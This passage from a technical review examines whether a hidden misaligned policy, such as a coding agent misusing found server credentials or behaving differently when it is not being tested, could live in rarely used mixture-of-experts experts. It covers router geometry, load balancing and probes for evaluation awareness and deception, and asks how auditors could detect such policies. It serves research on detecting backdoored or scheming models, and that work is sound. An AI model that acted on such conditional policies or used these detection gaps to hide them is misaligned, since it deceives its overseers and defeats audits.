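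0.9 × 0.5% / 6.25% ≈ 7%

The expert is about 14 times as likely to run for a Java token as for a typical token, yet 93% of the tokens it processes come from other text. Whether a researcher sees it as a specialist or a generalist therefore depends on whether they start from Java or from a list of the expert's tokens.

It also matters whether researchers measure which experts the router selects or how much each one contributes, because the eight experts selected for a token affect the output unequally. In layer 30, the largest of the eight gate weights averaged 0.23 and the smallest 0.07. For an active feature, the largest contributor supplied 51% of the total on average and the smallest 0.5%. The router may therefore select a Java expert for many tokens where that expert contributes very little.

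The early results on word identity are consistent with these findings. Common words appear in every subject and make up much of any text, so counts of routed tokens mostly show where the common words go. Zhou and colleagues found that these shared tokens account for part of the overlap between subjects, but that most of the difference between subjects remains when they compare only those tokens. So in these newer models, routing and neuron use together reflect more than the word itself.

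The evidence still conflicts on how coherent an expert is. The Java expert, at 87% on one theme, does not look like a bundle of 11 unrelated groups. The two sparse-autoencoder studies share no models and define an expert's features differently. Lasy and colleagues looked at what causes the router to select an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues looked at what the expert then contributes. The researchers also chose the four themes with published percentages to illustrate specialization, so those figures are not averages over all 128 experts.

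The disagreement could come partly from differences in how many experts the models have and what fraction of them run. Herbst and colleagues found that labels fitted better in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts, and that single neurons in those models were more likely to represent one concept. Both models that Lasy and colleagues studied run one expert in eight, while Qwen3-30B-A3B runs one in 16 and Kimi K3 runs one in 56. If this trend holds in the largest current models, their experts could be considerably more specialized than those in OLMoE, but this is an extrapolation because the studies used much smaller models.

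Even then, experts would probably have more than one job, because there are many more distinctions to draw than there are experts. Zhuo and colleagues found a million features in a single layer, which would come to about 1,170 for each of the 896 experts in a layer of Kimi K3. The researchers chose a million as their dictionary size, so it isn't a count of what the model knows, though each feature did become active at least once in their data.

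### Topics and dispositions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns topics, words and tasks. A disposition, such as a tendency to hide mistakes, is different because it could appear in text on any subject and at almost any word. None of the main roles that Herbst and colleagues describe is a disposition of this kind. Their method was very unlikely to find one, because it used short passages of ordinary text, which would rarely contain a model's own misbehavior.

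The closest direct evidence is a small course project, Siddiky's *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026), which compared Mixtral's routing on 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts. Of the 256 experts in the model's 32 layers, 216 handled similar shares of the tokens in both groups, 22 handled a noticeably larger share for harmless prompts, and 18 did so for harmful ones. Siddiky concludes that routing related to safety is spread widely and does not depend on one fixed set of experts.

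Siddiky also ablated the five experts with the strongest preference for harmless prompts and gave the model 100 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 24 to 14, with 18 refusals turning into compliance and 8 answers changing the other way. In a second test, Siddiky chose five experts by how sensitive the model's predictions were to each expert's router weights. Refusals fell from 34 to 22, with 15 turning into compliance and 3 answers changing the other way. The experts probably contribute to refusal, but neither test had a control that ablated comparable experts not suspected of doing so. Removing any five busy experts might have had a similar effect.

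This is weak evidence against isolation. An expert counted as shared if its share of a layer's tokens differed by less than five percentage points between harmful and harmless prompts. The average share is only 12.5%, so the test would miss subtle differences. Mixtral is also a poor model in which to look for specialists because it has only eight experts per layer. Moreover, a model can process a harmful request without being disposed to cause harm. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic, so even a clear difference in routing might have reflected only that.

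Other research shows that a few experts can greatly affect whether a model refuses a request. But Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert involved in a behavior may also have many other roles.

Limited evidence suggests that expert layers respond to what the model is doing as well as to the subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended tasks on the same kind of content, the important neurons overlapped by only 35%, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. Format differs from disposition and brings its own characteristic tokens, such as lists of lettered options. But the same format can occur across subjects, as a trigger context might.

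A narrow trigger may be the easiest part of a hidden policy for an expert to specialize in, because it can resemble a topic. If training can produce an expert that responds to Iranian districts, it could plausibly produce one that responds to server credentials. None of these studies tested whether the same expert would also push the model toward misusing the credentials.

### What a rare policy would share its expert with

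The second premise therefore looks plausible in a weak form. Training makes routers favor particular experts for narrow kinds of text, and a trigger context could be one such kind. There is little support for a stronger form, in which an expert handles the trigger context and almost nothing else. Even the Java expert, expert 50, had features unrelated to Java. It would have about 1,200 of them if it was a main contributor to 9,170 features, the average for experts in its layer.

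An expert that hosted a rare policy would probably also process unrelated, ordinary text. The interference argument makes this more likely, because a context that almost never occurs would rarely interfere with nearly any other kind of text. If the coding agent's policy shared an expert with text about spices and herbs, the two would hardly ever use it at the same time, so training would put little pressure on the model to separate them.

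Such an expert would fail a strict exclusivity test, though perhaps only narrowly if other experts could take over its ordinary work. That work would also make the expert harder to find, because a label based on ordinary text would describe the spices, and a log of its use would show it running regularly in harmless contexts. If the policy used its own neurons within the expert, as different subjects often seem to, engineers might be able to remove only those neurons.

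## Whether a router could recognize the trigger context

The first premise of the isolation argument is that the router can distinguish trigger contexts from others. The suspected experts' scores have to rise above those of competing experts when the coding agent finds the right credentials, and stay low in nearly all other text. The router computes each score with a single dot product, so the model has to do most of the recognition before the hidden state reaches the router.

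### What a linear router can tell apart

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, turn this limit into a theorem, their Proposition 1. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the router's rows, and let x and x′ be the hidden states of two tokens. In simplified form, the proposition is

‖Wx − Wx′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖x − x′‖

The left side measures how much the two tokens' scores differ over all the experts, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector. If two hidden states are close together, their scores must be close too, so the tokens will mostly go to the same experts, though they can still differ over an expert near the cutoff, as in the toy example. The full proposition gives a tighter bound because its main term counts only the directions in which hidden states vary most.

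The bound doesn't determine whether hidden states that are far apart get similar or different scores. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of tokens from 16 text sequences in the middle layer of five models and found both outcomes among distant pairs.

Hidden states that are far apart can get the same router scores because most directions don't affect those scores. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits each hidden state exactly into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that cannot. The first part has at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden state has 2,048 dimensions and each layer has 128 experts, so at most one sixteenth of the dimensions affect the scores.

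Suppose the hidden state in the toy example had a third entry, recording whether server credentials were nearby, and every router row had a zero in that position. The router would then give the hidden states (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 5) identical scores, and experts 2 and 4 would run for both. But those experts would also receive the third entry and could respond to it. The model could still have a hidden policy in these experts, but they also run for ordinary text, so the policy would fail the selectivity test.

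A router is unlikely to miss a trigger context completely. If the trigger changed the hidden state in a random direction, on average one sixteenth of the change's squared length would lie in the part that Qwen3-30B-A3B's router uses. But a small change may not affect which experts rank highest. Ye and colleagues found that routers in six models put their largest weights on entries of the hidden state that were already large. A simple classifier given only the largest 2% of entries could predict the top-scoring expert 38% to 78% of the time, compared with 1% to 4% when given random entries. Stronger signals could easily outweigh a faint one from the trigger context unless training had amplified it.

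Earlier layers have to write that record. Since each layer adds to the hidden state, an expert's score is a sum of contributions. Apart from a normalizing factor that all the terms share,

rᵢ = wᵢ · (initial vector) + Σ wᵢ · (attention outputs) + Σ wᵢ · (earlier expert layers' outputs)

*Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these terms in four models on short pieces of web text. The influence of the token's initial vector fell quickly with depth. After the first few layers, the outputs of earlier expert layers usually influenced routing more than attention did.

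An expert in layer 20 that runs only when credentials appear would depend on layers 1 to 19 to recognize them. Those layers also process everything else the agent does. A rarely used expert could contain the response to a trigger context, but most of the recognition would happen outside it.

### The same word in different contexts

Routing depends on context in the models tested. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The first layer sent the two tokens to mostly the same experts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts showed a similar pattern.

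This contradicts Xue and colleagues' finding that routing in OpenMoE depended on the token and hardly on its context. Wang and colleagues attribute the older result to insufficient training but did not test this explanation. The explanation would also have to account for the DeepSeek model in which Xue and colleagues found the same pattern.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports a sharper contrast in a small, purpose-built model. The experts used for the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" overlapped by only 14%, which is the overlap between two sets of four experts that share just one. The model has fewer than 100 million parameters and its experts are far simpler than those of a normal MoE model, so the number itself may not carry over.

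Routing also changes between processing a prompt and generating a response. Wang and colleagues gave an instruction-following MoE model pairs of related requests, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. During the responses, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompt routing did not predict which pairs would diverge.

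The late layers of gpt-oss-20b showed the same effect in a more extreme form. A difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts until the model began to answer the question. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. This barely affected predictions on prompts but harmed predictions much more when the text included the model's answers. They suspect the late layers were already preparing the model's standard opening words, which are similar whatever the question. A comparable model without reasoning training did not show this overlap in experts.

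For the coding agent, the experts behind a policy may therefore run only when the agent starts to write its next command, not when it reads the credentials. An engineer who compared routing on prompts with and without credentials could find no difference and wrongly conclude that the router does not distinguish them.

### Meaning along a path

Lasy and colleagues found that single experts often combine unrelated roles. Ye and colleagues argue that the sequence of experts a token passes through is much more specific. They recorded the top-scoring expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, and grouped the tokens that had the same nine experts. One group contained "Exhibition", "Showcase" and Chinese words for exhibitions. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and a Chinese word for blood lipids.

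To find the source of this pattern, they clustered tokens twice, once by the part of the hidden state that affects routing and once by the part that the router ignores. Both kinds of clusters were easy to interpret, but for different reasons. When clustering used the part that the router ignores, ten tokens sampled from a cluster included an average of 1.1 different tokens, so the clusters were mostly one word repeated. When it used the part that affects routing, the average was 4.3. In the middle layers, the part that the router ignores contained most of the information about a token's identity and language.

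Ye and colleagues also followed 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, in clock times, and before a list or statement took visibly different paths. A colon in a type annotation and one in a clock time are the same token, so this difference must come from context.

A path can be rare even if every expert on it is busy. The average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs for one token in 16. If five such experts in five layers ran independently of one another, all five would run for the same token about once in a million tokens:

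(1/16)⁵ = 1/1,048,576

Real routers are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. But the calculation shows that a policy could in principle depend on a path without depending on any rarely used expert. Each of the five experts would add its usual vector, and only the sum of all five would activate a later, nonlinear part of the network.

Such a policy would be hard to find by logging experts individually, because each one would run at a normal rate. It would fail the selectivity test for each expert but could pass it for the combination. It might pass the necessity test, since removing one expert could bring the sum below the level needed. It would probably fail the exclusivity test, because the model would also use all five experts for ordinary tasks.

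No experiment has shown a disposition that works this way. Ye and colleagues describe paths that group words by meaning or grammatical role, but they selected the published examples. They also tracked only the top-scoring expert in each layer, although gpt-oss-20b runs four.

### Forcing tokens onto a path

A routing path that correlates with a meaning might have no effect on what the model writes. Athmaram, Rao and Ma tested this in Qwen3-30B-A3B in *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026). They took a few tokens that clearly expressed a concept or a format and found the expert that most often scored highest for those tokens in each layer. While the model generated text, they added 8 to that expert's score in a band of middle layers. The router still chose the other seven experts, and they did not edit the hidden state directly. As a control, they gave the same boost to a random expert in each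 layer.

The first test used the colon. After a colon in a Python type annotation, the model normally wrote a type such as "int". When the researchers forced it onto the path for colons in clock times, it wrote strings of digits instead. The share of characters that were digits rose from 0.09 to 0.79, compared with 0.02 on a random path. But the model did not switch cleanly to writing times, and one published output is "188108824081".

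Next, they built a path from Chinese words about religion and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the path could not raise the probability of English religion words just by repeating the tokens it was built from. The probability of those words was 0.0083, about seven times the 0.0012 on a random path, but the generated text hardly changed. Similarly, a path for money raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the level on a random path, but they made up only about 1% of the text, no more than on a random path.

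Athmaram and colleagues think that digits reinforce themselves and religious words do not. After the model has written one digit, that digit is part of the context and makes another more likely. To test the first half of this explanation, they forced the clock-time path for only some of the 12 tokens generated:

| Tokens forced onto the clock-time path | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
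| First token only | 0.21 |
| First four tokens | 0.60 |
| All tokens after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All tokens | 0.79 |

A brief push at the start was therefore enough to produce much of the effect. The second half of the explanation, about religious words, is a hypothesis. The low absolute probability may account for much of the result by itself. At a probability of 0.0083, the model would write about one religious word in every 120 tokens, which a reader could easily miss.

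The intervention was also stronger than natural routing. An expert that ranks first without the boost has a gate weight of about 0.42, while a boosted expert had a weight of about 0.96. When the researchers set the religion experts' weights near 0.42, the probability of religious words was still 3.5 times that of the unmodified model, though the increase was not statistically significant on a second list of words. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts did not raise the probability at any weight. The choice of expert therefore mattered only when the expert contributed a large share of the layer's output.

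Of nine concepts, only religion and money had strong effects. Law had a weak effect, and the other six, including medicine, food and emotion, had no reliable effect. Forcing the religion path raised the frequency of religious words to 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.3 times in OLMoE, but lowered it to 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Of the four tests, forcing a path is the test of sufficiency. The researchers also made a first attempt at a necessity test by removing one naturally selected expert at a time, and found no reliable drop specific to the concept. They did not try removing a whole path.

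### Whether routing alone could switch on a policy

These results suggest that routing can start a simple pattern that then sustains itself, but has much less influence on a text's subject. A misaligned policy like stealing a server's files takes many coordinated steps, which a small shift in word probabilities would not produce. But an agent's actions become part of its context, so if routing made the agent write the first command, that command might make the second more likely, much as one digit makes another more likely. Nobody has tested whether this happens with actions.

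The experts in this experiment were also not trained to act as switches. If training had made an expert push strongly toward misuse in response to credentials, forcing tokens through that expert could have a much larger effect than forcing them through the religion path did.

Two studies that trained routers found broader changes. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) reports that updating only the last layer's router, with every expert frozen, changed results on competition mathematics in Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. According to *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025), tuning the router made models better at answering from supplied text, including on tasks outside the tuning data. Relying on supplied text is closer to a disposition than to a topic. In both studies, routing changed how the model used abilities it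 already had, which is what a switch would do under the isolation hypothesis.

### Reading "I am being tested" from hidden states

Server credentials are a concrete trigger, similar to the narrow topics in which experts already specialize. A more worrying policy might act whenever the model is not being tested. A router could respond to that only if the hidden state differed between tests and real use in a way that a dot product can detect.

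Researchers look for such information with linear probes. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built one for each layer of an 80-layer model by subtracting the average hidden state in deployment contexts from the average in testing contexts. The dot product of the resulting vector v with a new hidden state gives a score:

score = v · x

A linear probe's score has the same form as a router's score for an expert, wᵢ · x. A successful probe therefore shows that some router row could separate the two contexts, but it doesn't show that any existing row does.

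Probe results usually come as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each, the probe at the best layer separated test prompts from real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. The distinction was already present before the models were trained as assistants. However, the models were hardly more likely to mention being tested when the probe scored a prompt as more test-like.

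Some of this may reflect the layout of benchmark questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which standard probes mostly tracked prompt format, though a more careful design recovered a real signal. In the paper's own experiments on small Gemma models, probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 when the prompts were reworded, even though the rewording pushed the models' explicit judgments below chance.

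Recognition is harder to detect when the model does not mention it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized a test, while leaving the recognition out of its reasoning. None of ten linear probes could reliably predict the sign, and the best method of any kind had a median AUROC of 0.661. The model must still have used some internal information to decide when to write the sign. The researchers built the probes on the original model, before it had learned the sign, a disadvantage that a router trained together with the rest of its model would not have.

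All of these probes were applied to dense models. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) studied an MoE model, gpt-oss-20b, but compared only the model's answers to test-like and realistic prompts and did not examine hidden states. The idea that a router could detect a test is therefore an inference from dense models. The inference is reasonable because both kinds of model store context in the same kind of hidden state.

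### Reading deception

The evidence on deception includes MoE models, while earlier work used small dense ones. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes could tell deceptive from honest arguments with more than 90% accuracy in the best cases, but only at chance level in models with 1.5 billion parameters. They also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that carried the distinction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes matched to a particular type of deception could do considerably better than a universal one. A router row is a single direction, so one expert would be more likely to respond to a particular kind of deception than to deception in general.

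Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on the hidden states of several large MoE models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, using about 150,000 transcripts labeled by whether the assistant knowingly made a false statement. They then tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. On Kimi K3, a group of linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, and more complex probes that combined many layers and tokens reached 0.98. Some of the information was therefore in a form a single router could not use.

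These probes also relied on added questions, which a router would not have. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the hidden states for the answers "Yes" and "No". The question may have added information to the hidden state that was not there while the agent was working.

In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a dense model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with nonpaying users. A probe detected the lie almost perfectly when the model denied the goal to a business customer (AUROC 0.997), but when the model gave the same denial to a nonpaying user, the AUROC fell to 0.75 and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. A policy may therefore be detectable in the hidden state only while the trigger context is present.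 A router could use that signal to keep a policy going, but would need a separate cue, here the type of customer, to start it.

Even an accurate cue would not let a router reserve an expert for the trigger context, because trigger contexts are so rare. If the cue's scores for trigger cases and other cases follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches half of the trigger cases also catches about 23% of other cases at an AUROC of 0.7, 4% at 0.89 and 0.2% at 0.98. Even at 0.2%, nearly all the tokens the expert processed would be ordinary text.

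## Load balancing and the rarely used expert

Load balancing would push ordinary text toward the expert reserved for trigger contexts, even if the router could recognize those contexts perfectly. The third premise of the isolation argument is that load balancing still leaves room for an expert that hardly ever runs.

### Why developers balance the load

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early in training gets more updates and becomes better at processing them, so the router sends it still more. Researchers call this routing collapse. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without balancing, the first layer initially sent all its tokens to one expert. A second expert later took some of them, but the others remained "dead weights" that used memory and did almost nothing. Uneven load also slows training,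 because developers spread the experts over many processors, and the less busy processors must wait for the busiest.

The standard remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that training minimizes along with the model's prediction errors. For a layer with N experts, it is

auxiliary loss = α N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Many papers write E instead of N. Here fᵢ is expert i's share of the router's selections in a batch of text, Pᵢ is the average softmax value the router gives expert i over the same tokens, and α is a weight, commonly 0.01. The fᵢ and the Pᵢ each sum to 1. If all experts have equal shares, each fᵢ and each Pᵢ is 1/N, and N Σ fᵢPᵢ equals 1. Training cannot adjust fᵢ directly because it is a count, but it can adjust Pᵢ. Since the formula multiplies each Pᵢ by fᵢ, training reduces the loss most by lowering the scores of the busiest experts.

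DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on the adjustable bias that it adds to each expert's score, here called bᵢ. After each training step, the software compares every expert's load with the equal share:

bᵢ increases by γ if expert i received too few tokens, and decreases by γ if it received too many

For most of DeepSeek-V3's training, γ was 0.001, so the bias of an expert that never ran would rise by 1 in 1,000 steps. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, that would close the largest possible gap if its competitors' biases stayed the same.

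Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, compared these methods in small models built like OLMoE. They counted an expert as dead if its load was below 1% of the equal share, and as under-trained if it was below 25%. With 64 experts per layer, the results at the end of training were:

| Balancing method | Dead experts | Under-trained experts |
|---|---|---|
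| None | 16% to 24% | 45% to 56% |
| Auxiliary loss | 0% to 0.06% | 0.2% to 1.1% |
| Bias adjustment | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover three mixtures of training data. Both methods worked well, but only the auxiliary loss left a few experts far below their share.

### How much of an expert a rare trigger could fill

Consider a layer with 128 experts, 8 of which run for each token. An equal share is 8/128, or 6.25% of tokens. If trigger contexts make up 1 token in 100,000, or 0.001%, and the suspected expert runs for every one of them, they fill

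0.001% / 6.25% = 0.016%

of its work. This is an upper limit, because the expert may miss some trigger tokens. The limit rises as the expert's load falls:

| Expert's load | Share of all tokens | Most of its work that trigger contexts could fill |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 6.25% | 0.016% |
| A quarter of the equal share | 1.56% | 0.064% |
| A hundredth | 0.0625% | 1.6% |
| 1/3,125 | 0.002% | 50% |

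Even for an expert at the threshold for "dead", more than 98% of the tokens it processes would therefore come from ordinary text. For trigger contexts to supply half of its tokens, its load would have to be about 30 times lower still. Having more experts helps only a little. In Kimi K3, where an equal share is about 1.8% of tokens, trigger contexts could supply 0.056% of an average expert's tokens.

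### What it costs to leave one expert idle

The auxiliary loss adds up contributions from the whole layer, so a single idle expert barely changes it. If one of 128 experts never runs and has a softmax value of zero, and the other 127 share the work equally, then

N Σ fᵢPᵢ = 128 × 127 × (1/127)² = 128/127 ≈ 1.008

At α = 0.01, the loss rises by about 0.00008, which is tiny compared with a small language model's prediction loss of around 2.

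However, reserving an expert for such a rare context would gain even less. The penalty applies to the average over all tokens, while the benefit would come from only 1 token in 100,000. To offset the penalty, the reserved expert would have to reduce the prediction loss by about 8 on each trigger token, which means making the correct next token about 2,600 times as likely. Training would therefore not normally empty an expert to make room for a rare policy. A nearly idle expert would more likely be left over from an accident early in training, and it would stay idle only if balancing did not bring it back into use.

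The auxiliary loss might not. Hou and Yurtsever work out how much one training step changes expert i's score for a given token:

change in rᵢ = η (α / T) sᵢ (eᵢ − ē)

Here η is the learning rate, T is the number of tokens in the batch and sᵢ is the expert's softmax value for the token. The shortfall eᵢ is 1 for an idle expert, 0 for one with an equal share and negative for an overloaded one, and ē is the average shortfall weighted by the softmax values. An idle expert has the largest possible shortfall, but the formula multiplies it by sᵢ, which shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every point the expert's score drops. A score 10 points lower makes the pull on the expert about 22,000 times weaker. The loss can therefore bring an expert that narrowly misses selection back into use, but it hardly affects one with a very low score.

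This is a simplification because it treats each score as free to move independently, when one row of router weights determines an expert's scores for all tokens. Common optimizers such as AdamW also scale up small gradients, which could restore part of the pull.

The auxiliary loss has two other gaps. When imbalance improves prediction, the loss can only partly offset it; according to Hou and Yurtsever, the remaining imbalance shrinks as α grows but never reaches zero. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that perfect balance does not minimize the loss. For example, an expert that was always the router's ninth choice would never run, but if its average softmax value were 1/128 and the other experts were equal, the sum would be exactly 1, the same as with perfect balance. The pull on this expert would be fairly strong, though, so it would probably not stay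 idle for long.

The bias method avoids this weakness because it raises an idle expert's bias by the same amount at every step, however low the expert's score is. Hou and Yurtsever describe this as a ramp that eventually overcomes any gap. But DeepSeek's developers stopped adjusting the biases for the last 500 billion of the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 8,000 steps. An expert could have become less used in that period without its bias rising to compensate.

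### Equal selection, unequal influence

The bias method equalizes how often experts run but not how much they contribute, because the bias leaves gate weights unchanged.

Imagine an expert in a DeepSeek-V3 layer that scores 0.01 on ordinary text and 0.9 in trigger contexts, while its strongest competitors all score 0.5 and have no bias. A bias of 0.5 lifts it to 0.51 on ordinary text, just enough for selection. After division by the sum of the eight selected scores, its gate weights are

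ordinary text: 0.01 / (0.01 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.3%

trigger contexts: 0.9 / (0.9 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 20%

A log would show an expert in constant use, so the expert would fail the selectivity test. But it might pass the exclusivity test, because engineers could ablate it in ordinary contexts with little effect unless its output vectors were unusually large. The limits in the table above apply to how many tokens an expert processes, not to how much it influences them.

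This example is an inference from the formulas, but it has some indirect support. Hou and Yurtsever found that under the bias methods, the gate weights kept most of their preference for particular domains, even though the bias overrode that preference when experts were selected. An auditor would therefore need to log gate weights and output sizes as well as selections to find experts that rarely have much influence.

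### Balancing over a micro-batch, a sequence or the whole batch

Balancing also constrains an expert more strictly when developers measure the load over less text. Large training runs split each batch among many processors, giving each a micro-batch of perhaps a few thousand tokens. According to *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), most open-source training software calculated the auxiliary loss separately for each micro-batch. If a micro-batch contains only code, the loss pushes the router to spread that code evenly over all the experts, so no expert can specialize in code.

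Qiu and colleagues instead added up the selections from all the processors and balanced the load over the global batch. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, they measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

| Text used to measure the load | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Micro-batch of 2 sequences | 7.383 |
| 512 sequences from the global batch | 7.198 |
| Random tokens from the global batch, as many as in a micro-batch | 7.214 |

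The last row shows a control that uses no more tokens than the micro-batch but draws them from many different texts. It achieves nearly all of the improvement, so the benefit comes from the variety of the text rather than from a more precise count.

Experts also specialized more with global balancing. Many ran for more than 20% of the tokens in mathematics, whereas with micro-batch balancing none ran for more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. Qiu and colleagues think that micro-batch balancing partly explains why earlier studies of models such as Mixtral and OpenMoE found so little specialization by subject.

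Timing also mattered. Switching from micro-batch to global balancing a tenth of the way through training reduced perplexity only to 7.283, and switching halfway reduced it only to 7.322. Qiu and colleagues attribute these limited gains to routers settling early, so the balancing method used at the start of training may have a lasting effect on which experts specialize.

DeepSeek's developers obtained similar results when they compared balancing within each sequence with balancing over the whole batch. In models with about 1 billion parameters, the prediction loss was 2.258 with a sequence-level auxiliary loss, and 2.253 with either the bias method or a batch-level auxiliary loss. DeepSeek-V3 therefore balances mainly over the batch. It also has a sequence-level loss to prevent extreme imbalance, but its α is only 0.0001.

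Current models generally use the looser forms. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 uses a global-batch loss, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use biases. These forms remove one obstacle to a hidden policy, because an expert may run constantly in one kind of document and seldom in others. The main obstacle remains, because the expert still has to reach its quota overall. A rare trigger context can't fill that quota, so the expert has to take on other material. This fits Lasy and colleagues' suggestion that balancing helps create experts with unrelated roles.

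### Signals shared by every token in a batch

Balancing can also affect which information the router uses. Wang and colleagues, whose Proposition 1 limits how differently a router can score similar hidden states, address this in their Proposition 2. They write the hidden state of token t as

xₜ = μ + ξₜ

where μ is a vector shared by all the tokens in the batch, and ξₜ is what distinguishes one token from another. The ξₜ average out to zero. In place of the usual auxiliary loss they use a simpler one, the squared distance between the experts' average softmax values and perfect equality.

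If the scores are small, expert i's softmax value is roughly

1/N + (rᵢ − average score) / N

Averaging this over the batch cancels the ξₜ terms, leaving only the effect of μ on expert i compared with its average effect on all the experts. The loss is therefore close to its minimum only if

w₁ · μ ≈ w₂ · μ ≈ … ≈ w_N · μ

The shared vector then raises or lowers every expert's score equally, so it doesn't affect which experts rank highest. For example, suppose every hidden state in a batch had a 5 in its third entry, and only expert 1's router row had a nonzero weight there, of 0.5. Expert 1 would get 2.5 extra points for every token, and balancing would push the router to remove that advantage.

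The real auxiliary loss is different, and the model is also trained to predict text, so Wang and colleagues expect only a partial effect. They found signs of it in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with an auxiliary loss. The hidden states within a sequence became more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the router's scores did not, because the router responded only weakly to the shared direction. They saw no such suppression in Trinity-Mini or Moonlight, which use the bias method. But those two models were trained with a different optimizer, and Trinity-Mini's hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so the comparison does not show that the balancing method caused the difference.

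We can only infer how this affects a hidden policy. Suppose that after the coding agent finds the credentials, attention adds the same "act now" vector to the hidden state of every later token. If developers balance the load over a micro-batch that consists mostly of this transcript, the vector is a shared direction, and balancing discourages the router from using it to switch experts. If they balance over a global batch of 1,024 sequences, one such transcript contributes about a thousandth of the average, so balancing hardly discourages this. Global balancing may therefore make it easier for the router to switch experts based on the whole context.

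Even micro-batch balancing would provide limited protection. It could suppress the signal only if transcripts with the trigger appeared in training while balancing was on. It would probably not suppress a signal present only at the token where the agent begins its next command, because the rest of the batch would not share that signal. Suppression would also affect only the router, so the policy could remain in experts that run anyway, though it would not be isolated there.

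### Loads in trained models

A model balanced during training can still use its experts unevenly on a particular kind of text. In OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues found that one expert in the first layer ran for nearly all tokens from scientific papers, whereas an equal share would be 12.5%. Other experts ran much less than their equal share on certain types of text, though the load was much more even on general web pages. In a vision-language version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Xu and colleagues found experts that ran over 30 percentage points more often for mathematics problems than for general instructions. *From Score Distributions to Balance* (2025) also reports uneven loads when a DeepSeek chat model solved school mathematics problems.

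An expert that looks idle in a test may specialize in something the test leaves out. Completely unused experts seem rare when the data is broad. In models with 128 or 256 experts per layer, *GatePro* (2025) counted the experts that received no tokens in a training step. The number fell to nearly zero within 4,000 steps in the shallow layers, but deeper layers took longer.

Nearly idle experts appear when the data changes and balancing stops. Hou and Yurtsever trained the released OLMoE model further on code alone. Without balancing, 11 of its 1,024 experts (1.07%) ended up below a hundredth of the equal share, and 29% ended up below a quarter. In an average layer, the busiest expert ran for about 85% of all tokens. With the auxiliary loss, no experts fell below a hundredth of the equal share, but 1.6% were still below a quarter, or 6.9% if the model was first trained further on its earlier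 data. With the bias methods, no experts fell below a quarter.

Those 11 experts come closest in this evidence to the rarely used expert of the third premise. But Hou and Yurtsever measured the experts' load on code, so these 11 may have been used heavily on other text. Nothing suggests that any of them held a separate policy.

Usage is also a poor guide to importance among rarely used experts. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that removing the least used 25% of experts from gpt-oss and a DeepSeek coding model reduced performance by more than 10%. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) adapted models to a task by changing only their prompts, and found that the adapted models depended on some rarely used experts in ways that usage counts did not reveal. Both results concern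 ordinary tasks, but they show that a rarely used expert can hold something the model needs.

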